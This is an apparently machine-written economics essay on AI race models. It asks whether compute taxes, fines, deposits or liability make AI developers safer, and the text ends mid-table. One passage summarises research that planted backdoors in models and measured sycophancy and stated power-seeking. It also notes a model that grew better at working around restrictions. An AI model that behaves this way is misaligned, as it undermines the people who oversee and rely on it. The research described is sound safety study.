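The clean firm's profit rises from $1,111 to $1,600 as the tax goes from $20 to $40. Simpson shows that at most one of two such firms can gain from a higher tax, and only if the tax hurts its rival more. A government can learn something from which firm asks for the tax. It should be more careful about the rate that firm suggests, because at the firm's preferred rate, raising the tax further normally reduces the combined gains of buyers and producers.

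### Training costs as the price of entry

Some of the theory carries over to AI, where the $100 stands for what a developer spends on research and training before it has a model to sell. If five developers compete roughly as Cournot firms do, Buchanan's correction should be about a fifth as large as it would be for a monopolist. If a tax on tokens drove one of them out of the market, many of its customers would switch to a rival, and society would save the cost of the departed developer's next training run.

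I am less sure that there are too many developers. Mankiw and Whinston's result weakens when products differ, because a newcomer then gives buyers a choice they value but can't charge them for all of that benefit. In some of their cases, too few firms enter. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) also found that entry is usually too low when the same investors hold stakes in several existing firms. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. If there are already too few developers, losing one to a tax is a drawback.

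The theory also assumes that firms decide whether to pay the set-up cost after the government announces the tax, but the leading AI developers have already spent a great deal. *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization* (Schoonbeek and de Vries, 2008) makes a similar point about markets that exist before the tax, where a high rate may benefit an incumbent by keeping a rival out.

This creates a credibility problem. Suppose the government promises a $20 tax and five firms set up. They can no longer recover their set-up costs, so the government would do better to cut the tax to $8. If firms expect this, more of them will enter. In the example, six firms enter, the government charges $10, and welfare is $1,200 instead of $1,250. Xu and Lee also find that setting the tax before entry always gives higher welfare in a market that includes a state-owned firm. Since developers need a new model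 every few months, a government that taxed AI would face this temptation repeatedly.

Carlton and Loury's point may be the most useful one for catastrophic risk. If the danger comes with each very capable model rather than each token, it is like the start-up smoke. A fee for each developer or model would then fit better than a tax on tokens, as the launch fee did for the monopolist.

The firms' behavior carries over least to AI developers. The closest this literature comes to a race is an example from Mankiw and Whinston in which firms collude on price after entering the market. Total output stays at the monopoly level however many firms enter, but they keep entering until their total set-up costs equal the monopoly profit. With the numbers here and no tax, sixteen firms would each pay $100 to share a profit of $1,600. Developers that all pay for training runs to win parts of the same market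 may be doing something similar.

But each of those sixteen firms pays a fixed price for an equal share. A frontier developer chooses how much to spend, may win a larger share by outspending its rivals or releasing first, and can save time by testing less. If a tax drove out one developer, the others would have more to win and might spend more on training.

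## What a higher input price does to safety in race models

Race models centre on a choice between speed and safety that Cournot firms never face. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the first of these models, which fits in a few lines.

In the model, each of n teams has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind a rival's success) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

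Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety just adds risk. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e is only 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

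These teams buy nothing, so a tax on their inputs would have no effect. Later models add spending, and across the family a tax can enter in five places:

- **The input price.** A tax on compute makes effort more expensive.
- **The prize.** A tax on the winner's profits makes winning worth less.
- **The cost of disaster.** A harm charge makes a disaster more expensive for the developer that causes it.
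- **Total resources.** A levy or cap can shrink the pool of compute that the whole industry has to divide.
- **A penalty on unsafe conduct.** A government can fine a developer for skipping tests, whether or not anything goes wrong.

A compute tax raises the input price, but its effect on safety is hard to predict because developers would buy less compute both for making models powerful and for making them safe.

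### Performance and safety from the same compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out which effect is larger. Each developer buys compute at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of a safe outcome. The other symbols are:

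- Xp and Xs are the compute spent on performance and on safety.
- B and A measure how productive the developer is at each.
- β is the percentage by which performance rises when performance compute rises by 1%.
- α is the percentage by which the safety odds rise when safety compute rises by 1%.
- θ is the percentage by which the safety odds fall when performance rises by 1%. It measures the safety–performance tradeoff, the degree to which more capable systems are costlier to make safe.

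If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. θ can even be negative. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they perform well and are safe.

The formula for performance has some support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ten times as much training compute tends to improve models by a predictable amount, and this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But the pattern is empirical and could break down, and it predicts technical scores rather than commercial success. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the pattern implied. The formula for safety has much less support. In 2023, Jensen and colleagues could point only to a few benchmarks on which safety had scaled similarly.

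The developers then enter a contest, meaning that they spend resources they can't recover for a better chance at a prize. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. Its expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The prize is worth 1, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, and d is the harm a disaster does to the developer beyond the lost prize. Any developer can cause a disaster in the main version, but only the winner can in another version.

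Jensen and colleagues could not solve for the Nash equilibrium with algebra in general, so they used a computer program. It starts with a guess at every developer's spending, then repeatedly computes each developer's best response to the others until nothing changes. They tested each claim at many combinations of parameters and describe the claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

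### When a higher price makes developers safer

Their first claim is that, when developers are identical, a higher compute price raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ > α/β. This held in both versions of the model. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the condition, but the formula, the plotted example and the conclusion match the version given here. Their other claims are about developers that differ from one another.

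Suppose a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c. The change in safety compute multiplies its safety odds by c^α. The change in performance compute multiplies performance by c^β, which multiplies the safety odds by c^(−θβ). Together, the two changes multiply the odds by c^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, growing makes the developer less safe and shrinking makes it safer.

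For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and each developer starts with odds of 9 to 1. A tax then makes each developer halve all its compute.

- If θ = 2, less safety compute multiplies the odds by 0.71, but lower performance multiplies them by 2. The odds rise to 12.7 to 1, and the chance of a safe outcome goes from 90% to about 93%.
- If θ = 0.5, less safety compute again multiplies the odds by 0.71, while lower performance multiplies them by only 1.19. The odds fall to 7.6 to 1, and the chance of a safe outcome goes from 90% to about 88%.

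This is only the scaling step. It assumes that developers divide their compute in the same proportions as before, and in general they won't.

With two identical developers and d = 0, the rest is short enough to do by hand. Each developer buys compute of each kind until one more unit is worth only its price, which gives

r × Xs = α × σ × ½/(1 + s)

r × Xp = β × σ × [¼ − θ × ½/(1 + s)]

The left-hand sides are amounts of money, and the price doesn't appear on the right. So if the odds stay the same, a developer's spending on each kind of compute doesn't depend on the price, and doubling the price halves both quantities. At θ = α/β, halving both leaves the odds unchanged, so developers buy half as much of each kind in equilibrium. At any other θ, the odds change and the developers divide their compute differently.

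With θ = 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve, and further safety work becomes less valuable to the developer. The developer cuts safety compute by 56% and performance compute by only 44%, which undoes about half of the improvement. With θ = 0.5, the odds get worse, so the developer cuts safety compute slightly less than performance compute. The table shows each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster, starting from 90%.

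| θ | All compute halved, same split | Price of all compute doubles | Price of performance compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 91.4% | 92.7% |

Both developers have to avoid a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one starts at 81%. The effects are small for such a large price change. A 10% tax would move each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster by at most 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

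The same condition applies when compute gets cheaper. If θ is above the threshold, falling chip prices make the race more dangerous each year, and a tax would offset some of the added danger.

### Exempting safety compute

The last column of the table shows a tax only on performance compute, which follows Plott's advice to tax the smoke and not the cleaning. This tax makes developers safer in all three rows, and would for any θ above zero, because the government no longer makes safety more expensive.

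The two kinds of compute are hard to tell apart. Jensen and colleagues note that compute is dual-use, so a developer that gets it cheaply for one purpose can use it for the other. Some safety work is also built into other work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the compute cost of the work it covers. A flat compute tax would make that monitoring more expensive too.

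Exempting safety work would cost the government little revenue at first. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But the company measured that share itself, when it gained nothing by reporting a higher one. An exemption would give every developer a reason to classify more of its work as safety.

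### Does safety get harder as models grow?

If a government taxes all compute alike, whether the tax improves or worsens safety depends on θ. Nobody has measured θ directly, but researchers have begun to answer an equivalent question, which is whether safety compute has to grow proportionally faster than performance compute to keep the safety odds constant. The safety compute required is proportional to Xp^(θβ/α), where Xp is performance compute. That exponent is above 1 exactly when θ > α/β, and in that case a higher price improves safety.

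Canale (2026) measured exponents of roughly this kind in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Canale trained models of different sizes until they met a fixed safety target, then looked at how the compute for that corrective training grew with the number of parameters.

| Problem | Models | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text that fools a spam filter | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 |
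| False answers | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | −0.05 |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | 0.48 |
| Agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | 0.89 |

With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much corrective compute. All four estimates are below 1, although the uncertainty range for the last one extends well above 1. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that θ is below the threshold and that a tax on all compute would make developers less safe.

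There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. For false answers and stated wishes, the exponents rose with model size and were close to 1 at 72 billion parameters, with wide margins of error. Canale also shows that if different problems grow at different rates, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so estimates from small models are too low for large ones. The three Qwen2.5 figures also leave out the computing needed to find the problems. In those experiments, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

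The hardest problem gave no usable exponent. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in five models. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every model size. When they didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. A dangerous tendency that developers don't know about may be more like this second case than like a tendency to give false answers.

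Other recent results are mixed. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model was often unsafe where the smaller one had been safe, while in the Qwen3.6 family the larger model was usually the safer one. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 open models that plan a robot's actions. Their safety rate improved with size, but at only 0.45 times the rate of their planning ability. A θ above zero means that safety gets worse as performance improves, other things equal, so this slower improvement is not evidence for a high θ. Safety improved mainly because more of the larger models' plans worked at all.

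These tests measure how often an AI model misbehaves, whereas s in the race model is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which also depends on what a misbehaving AI can do. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but was also much more capable than earlier ones, used more autonomously, and better at working around restrictions. A new model could therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be more likely to cause a disaster. Behaviour also does not improve with every release, since the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's alignment tests.

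In AI research, "safety tax" usually refers to the effect of safety work on performance, the opposite of the link discussed here, and it has nothing to do with government taxes. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic examples to a model's early training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety work reduces performance only by taking compute away from it.

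The evidence leans towards θ below the threshold for the visible faults of small and medium-sized models, but there is almost no evidence for failures that could cause a catastrophe. A government that raised the price of all compute to make AI safer would be guessing whether the effect would be positive or negative. The case for exempting safety work would therefore be strong, even if developers used some of the exempt compute for other purposes.

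### What happens when the assumptions change

The model keeps the number of developers fixed, but a higher price alone gives neither developer a reason to quit, because it leaves each one's total spending almost unchanged. In the example with θ = 1, each developer spends about 10% of the value of the prize and expects to come out about 30% ahead, both before and after the price doubles. Real developers also have set-up costs and lenders, so a tax could still push out one that was barely surviving. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, losing a rival would increase safety.

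The prize is also fixed, although a more capable model would presumably earn its developer more. Suppose the prize is proportional to the winner's performance. A higher price then lowers performance, which lowers the prize, which lowers spending again. In the example with θ = 1, doubling the price cuts compute to a quarter of its original level instead of half. The threshold stays at α/β. Assuming a fixed prize may therefore understate the size of a tax's effect, but it doesn't change the sign, at least when d = 0.

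A third simplification is that developers use a single input for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues chose compute because it matters so much to progress in deep learning and developers can adjust it more easily than the number of researchers. If safety work depends more on researchers and less on compute than capability work does, a compute tax falls mostly on performance, and the last column of the table is more accurate. Automated monitoring weakens this effect because it makes safety work depend more on compute.

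Compute also has a third use, serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take extra safety compute either from its customers or from capability research. In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the risk to 51% without delaying any new capability. A developer facing a compute tax could cut back on serving customers and leave its safety and capability research unchanged. It would lose revenue but not fall behind in the race.

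Safety also has no effect on who wins the contest. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), by contrast, competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit. Competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. These results may apply better to everyday reliability, which customers notice, than to the risk of catastrophe.

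Finally, the model has no time dimension, so it can't include the most commonly mentioned benefit of slowing down, which is that safety researchers get longer to work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes it. In that paper, safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later AI model less dangerous, but each extra month also prolongs exposure to existing AI models. Slowing down reduces the risk in the baseline scenario and raises it in a version where all the danger comes from existing AI models.

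Gan's scenario also suggests that a moderate tax would not slow development much. If a developer cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 25%, the most dangerous period of development lasts 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the total stock of compute doubles every six months in the scenario, and the same growth would weaken the effect of a one-off tax.

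### Punishing unsafe conduct

A fine for cutting corners doesn't depend on θ in the same way, because it makes unsafe development more expensive relative to safe development. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies how large the fine should be in a many-round race between two developers. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them, which is faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been paying better.

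Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The outcome then depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below 33%, both developers are better off if both skip precautions, and that is what they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off if both were careful, but each skips precautions to win the prize.
- Above 78%, both are careful without any encouragement.

Only the middle range needs a policy. Han and colleagues compared careful developers that punish a careless rival by slowing it down with careful developers that reward a careful rival by speeding it up. In both cases, the developer that punishes or rewards also slows itself down. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when it slowed the rewarding developer a lot and sped up the rival even more.

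When the risk was below 33%, strong and cheap punishment caused over-regulation. Careful developers took over by punishing their rivals, even though both sides would have done better by moving fast. Rewards didn't cause over-regulation, because developers that paid for them lost out to careful ones that didn't, and those lost out to fast ones. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown and that punishment is better when the risk is clearly high.

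Jensen and colleagues describe this work too broadly as a study of government taxes and subsidies. The punishers are rival developers, who might report misconduct or refuse to collaborate, and the punishment reduces speed instead of taking money. A state fine could work differently, especially if a developer is willing to pay it to stay ahead.

The warning about over-regulation is also based only on the developers' own losses, which is why moving fast can look acceptable at a risk as high as 33%. If each disaster also caused outsiders losses ten times as large as the developer's prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 3%. In a catastrophe, the damage to outsiders could be thousands of times the prize, so a tough penalty would do harm at almost no level of risk.

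## Why firms race even when they expect a bad outcome

In Han and colleagues' model of a race, developers skip precautions to win a valuable prize. A developer might race even if it concludes that the disaster it risks outweighs the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, explain how this can be rational. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms compete to build it first, and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first. Safety work makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. They report four results:

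- If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.
- There is a critical number of firms. Below it, each firm expects to gain from AGI. Above it, each expects to lose, but they all keep racing.
- Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner.
- Those extra resources make AGI safer on one side of the critical number and more dangerous on the other.

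### Why nobody drops out

A toy model with invented numbers, different from theirs, gives the same four results. Several identical firms share the industry's resources equally, and each puts a share x into speed and the rest into safety. AGI would arrive in six months on average if the whole industry put everything into speed, and in two years if it put in a quarter. The race ends when the first firm builds AGI, and its system causes a disaster with probability x, the share that firm put into speed. If there is no disaster, the winner gets $100 billion and the others get nothing. A disaster costs every firm $100 billion, including any that dropped out. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

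Winning is worth 100 − 200x to a firm, in billions of dollars. A little more speed makes winning likelier, but it also makes the firm's own system riskier, which takes off another 200x. Extra speed therefore brings in 100 − 400x. In exchange the firm gives up u, the amount it expected from carrying on, because a win ends the race. It adds speed until the two are equal:

100 − 400x = u

If u is zero, x is 25%. Each of n firms then has a 1/n chance of winning, so AGI is worth 75/n − 25 to each, which is zero at the critical number of three firms. The last two columns show the effect of a tax that halves every firm's resources.

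| Firms | Risk of disaster | Average wait (years) | Value of the race to each firm | Risk after the tax | Wait after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 4.3 | $53.7bn | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 2.3 | $14.6bn | 22.1% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 2.0 | $0 | 25.0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 27.8% | 1.8 | −$11.4bn | 27.3% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 29.9% | 1.7 | −$19.6bn | 29.1% | 3.4 |

With five firms, each expects to lose $11.4 billion. A firm that dropped out while the other four carried on would expect to lose $22.7 billion, because it would still face the disaster but could no longer win, so it stays in. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. Since a catastrophe hits firms whether they are in the market or not, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

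### A tax on resources can push risk either way

The tax always slows arrival, and in the table it roughly doubles the wait with two or more firms. But it raises the risk with one or two firms and lowers it with five or ten.

A longer wait makes both gains and losses matter less today, so it moves u towards zero from either side. With two firms, u is positive. Each firm is careful because it has something to lose by ending the race badly, and the tax weakens that motive. With five firms, u is negative. Each firm is reckless because it would like to end the race on its own terms, and the tax weakens that motive too. In both cases, x moves towards 25%.

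UChicago Harris describes the same pattern in the paper. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms spend some of them on it. Dziuda concluded that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

The toy race leaves out two effects that matter for a tax. It assumes that a firm working at half the scale, with the same split, runs the same risk, which excludes the effect of input prices in Jensen and colleagues' model. It also ignores the benefit of the longer wait, though two extra years of safety research by others could reduce risk by far more than half a percentage point.

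The sign of the effect depends on whether developers expect to gain or lose from AGI, which outsiders can't easily tell. Suppose five equal firms each have a one in five chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 10%. Each firm's expected gain is 18% of the prize and its expected loss is 10% of the damage it would suffer, so it expects to lose overall only if it would lose more than 1.8 times the prize in a disaster. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, which may well be less than that. But the people who run it would die in the worst case, and they might weigh that more heavily than any profit.

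Some staff put the risk at least that high. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Such estimates don't settle whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because that also depends on the size of the prize.

### Commitment, mergers and a public project

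Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other policies can improve welfare in some environments. Mergers shift resources from speed to safety. In the toy race, if five firms merged into two and kept all their resources, the risk would fall from 27.8% to 21.4%. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm could also commit to going slowly, and if rivals believed it, they should slow down too.

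How much rivals slow when one firm does depends on the model. In the toy race with five firms, if one firm cuts its speed share to 20%, the other four go from 27.8% to 27.3%. The response is larger in Gan's calibrated race between three labs. When one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, where N is the number of labs. With a smaller prize, they speed up. The threshold is 3 times that value for three labs and 15 times for five.

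If the five firms in the toy race could agree on a single speed share and enforce it, they would choose 5.4%. AGI would take about nine years to arrive instead of under two, and each firm would expect to gain $7 billion instead of losing $11.4 billion. So firms that expect to lose money by racing have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita said that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely acts of "public-minded restraint".

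### A disaster that drops out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker result with two countries, the United States and China, that are each deciding when to release AGI. Releasing costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise a disaster costs each country D. In the winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are:

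- release first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- come second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so a country that compares them will release first whenever πV is larger than I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose the cost is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, and a disaster would cost each country $200 billion. Each country is ready to release once AGI is worth $12.5 billion. Counting the disaster, the country that releases doesn't break even until AGI is worth $62.5 billion, and the two countries together don't until it is worth $112.5 billion. Tan calls the range between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion the "suicide region", because a country will release there even though it expects to lose. If the disaster cost twice as much, each country would still be ready to release at $12.5 billion, but the releasing country's break-even point would rise to $112.5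 billion. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without delaying release.

If a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the prospect of a shared disaster gives it more reason to race. Suppose each country puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Each then expects that releasing first would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20 billion. That is more than the cost of release, so each country would release even a system with no economic value. Tan quotes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI giving similar reasons for competing.

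Tan proposes a liability, P, that a country pays only if it releases a system that turns out to be unsafe. This raises the point of release to (I + (1 − π)P)/π. The timing of release is right for the two countries together when P equals 2D, or $400 billion in the example.

Pigou's rule would set the charge at half that amount, the $200 billion of damage that one country's release does to the other. The rule assumes that the polluter already counts the damage to itself. In this race the country ignores that damage too, because it expects to suffer it anyway, so the charge has to cover the damage to both countries. If the disaster also hurt people outside the two countries, the charge would have to include their losses too.

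A harm charge due after a disaster is useless if nobody is left to collect it, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but any smaller deposit still raises the threshold for release.

The necessary deposit is smaller than the formula implies. The formula assumes the developer has a 20% chance of paying $400 billion, but a developer that released without a certificate would lose its deposit for certain, so $80 billion would deter it just as well. This is the expected damage to the two countries, paid in advance, like the launch fee for a monopolist. A developer with a certificate would pay nothing, so the scheme depends on the certificates being reliable.

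### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One objection is that this description fails when a disaster is likely enough or bad enough.

Suppose two developers can each build AGI or hold back. Winning is worth $100 billion, a disaster costs each of them $900 billion, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one developer's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

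| What happens | Risk of 8% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $0 | $0 |
| It builds and the rival holds back | $20bn | −$100bn |
| It holds back and the rival builds | −$72bn | −$180bn |
| Both build | −$26bn | −$140bn |

At a risk of 8%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival also builds. If the rival holds back, a developer that builds risks losing $900 billion to win $100 billion, and a 20% risk is too high to make that worthwhile. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both build and one where both hold back. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 10%, which is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the damage.

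The last two rows show Tan's cancellation. A firm that joins a rival already building gains $46 billion at the lower risk and $40 billion at the higher one, and the $900 billion affects neither figure. But the $900 billion counts in full when the rival holds back, so Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. Tan says so in reply to Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model makes cooperation stable once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan argues that their model describes the choice before a race starts, and that the race has already started.

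In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed during the race, and the size of the risk again affects whether they race. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a common disaster, which becomes more likely the further the leader moves beyond it. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and a measured pace can be equilibria. The slower pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them.

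*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that whether firms race to disaster can depend on how well they observe each other. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so firms that stop can keep earning from what they have already built. When monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. No such equilibrium would exist if both firms could see each other's decisions immediately.

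*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that much safety research consists of evaluating risk, which is useful only if developers hold back when the results are bad. Racing makes them less likely to hold back and leaves less time for research at each level of capability. A government that joins a race hoping to make the technology safe along the way would therefore weaken the research it relies on.

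The stag hunt argument has a weakness too. Whether a developer builds alone depends on the risk it would face without rivals hurrying it, which is presumably lower than the risk in a race. In the toy race, one of the five firms, left alone with its own resources, would put 18% into speed instead of 28% and would still go ahead.

How long the tax has to last depends on the risk. At 8% risk, a fee for building has to exceed $46 billion to stop developers that expect their rivals to build, and it has to stay in place because a developer building alone would gain $20 billion without it. At 20% risk, a fee above $40 billion would end the race, and the government could then remove it because neither developer would want to start again alone. This assumes each could check that the other had stopped.

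### What developers do

Developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic added a similar clause to its policy, arguing that it would add little to the danger if a rival was already creating it. This reasoning is very close to Tan's cancellation effect.

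In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. In Tan's model, nobody would keep such a promise without a share of the winner's prize.

Public statements in September 2026 fit Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account rather well. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the frontier labs to slow down together. According to a sceptical commentary, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Musk's signature is hard to explain as a front-runner's attempt to freeze the race,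 because SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five frontier developers. A company that is behind might still hope to catch up during a slowdown.

The companies then signed a weaker agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, even requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, would cut the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the safety gain by racing faster, raising capability research from half of their compute to three quarters.

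Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer giving up restraint. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind the abilities of its AI systems, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company in either model would do the same, since stopping alone forfeits the prize and removes little of the danger. But so would a company that cared only about revenue, so the decision is weak evidence for the models. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts a costly limit that also binds its rivals.

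## Why charging for harm may not stop early release

A developer pays a harm charge only if its system causes damage, so one that tests its systems well should rarely have to pay. This gives developers a reason not to release early, but in a race the charge has to outweigh the gain from being first as well as the ordinary profit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two competing firms and finds that both may release untested systems even though each would earn more if both tested first.

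### Two firms choose when to release

The model has two periods. In the first, each firm either releases its AI system at once or holds it back for testing. Release reveals whether the system is safe. An unsafe system causes damage straight away, the firm pays for some of it, and then withdraws the system. A firm that held back can release in the second period if its system passes the test. The outcome depends on six numbers:

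- **λ** is the chance that a system is unsafe.
- **L** is what a firm with the whole market pays if its system is unsafe. Two firms that release together pay half each.
- **k** is the share of the market that the first firm to release keeps if the other follows later. It lies between a half and 1.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe.
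- **δ** is the weight on the second period relative to the first.
- **β** is the chance that a test catches an unsafe system. Tests never fail a safe one.

Choi and colleagues call L liability and don't analyse a tax. Treating L as a charge for harm goes beyond their paper, but the firm loses the same amount whether it pays victims or the treasury.

### Racing when both would rather wait

Suppose that tests are perfect (β = 1), so the firms would learn nothing from an early release that they would not learn from a test. If the two firms acted together, they would wait whenever the expected charge exceeded the first period's expected profit. That excess is their expected loss from early release.

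A firm acting alone also counts the gain from pre-emption:

δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (k − ½) × profit per period

The chance that both systems are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). This matters because a developer gains from a lead only if its rival has a safe system to sell later.

If the gain from pre-emption is larger than the expected loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is between half the expected loss and all of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the expected loss, both firms test first. The threshold is half because two firms that release together split the market, and so split the expected loss.

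In this example, λ = 0.55, k = 0.9 and ρ = δ = 1, and a safe system earns its seller $10 billion a period. With a charge of $10 billion, early release brings in an expected $4.5 billion in the first period and costs an expected $5.5 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The gain from pre-emption is 0.45 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $1.8 billion, which exceeds the loss, so both firms release early. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods, in billions of dollars, at this charge and two higher ones.

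| What happens | Charge of $10bn | Charge of $13bn | Charge of $16bn |
|---|---|---|---|
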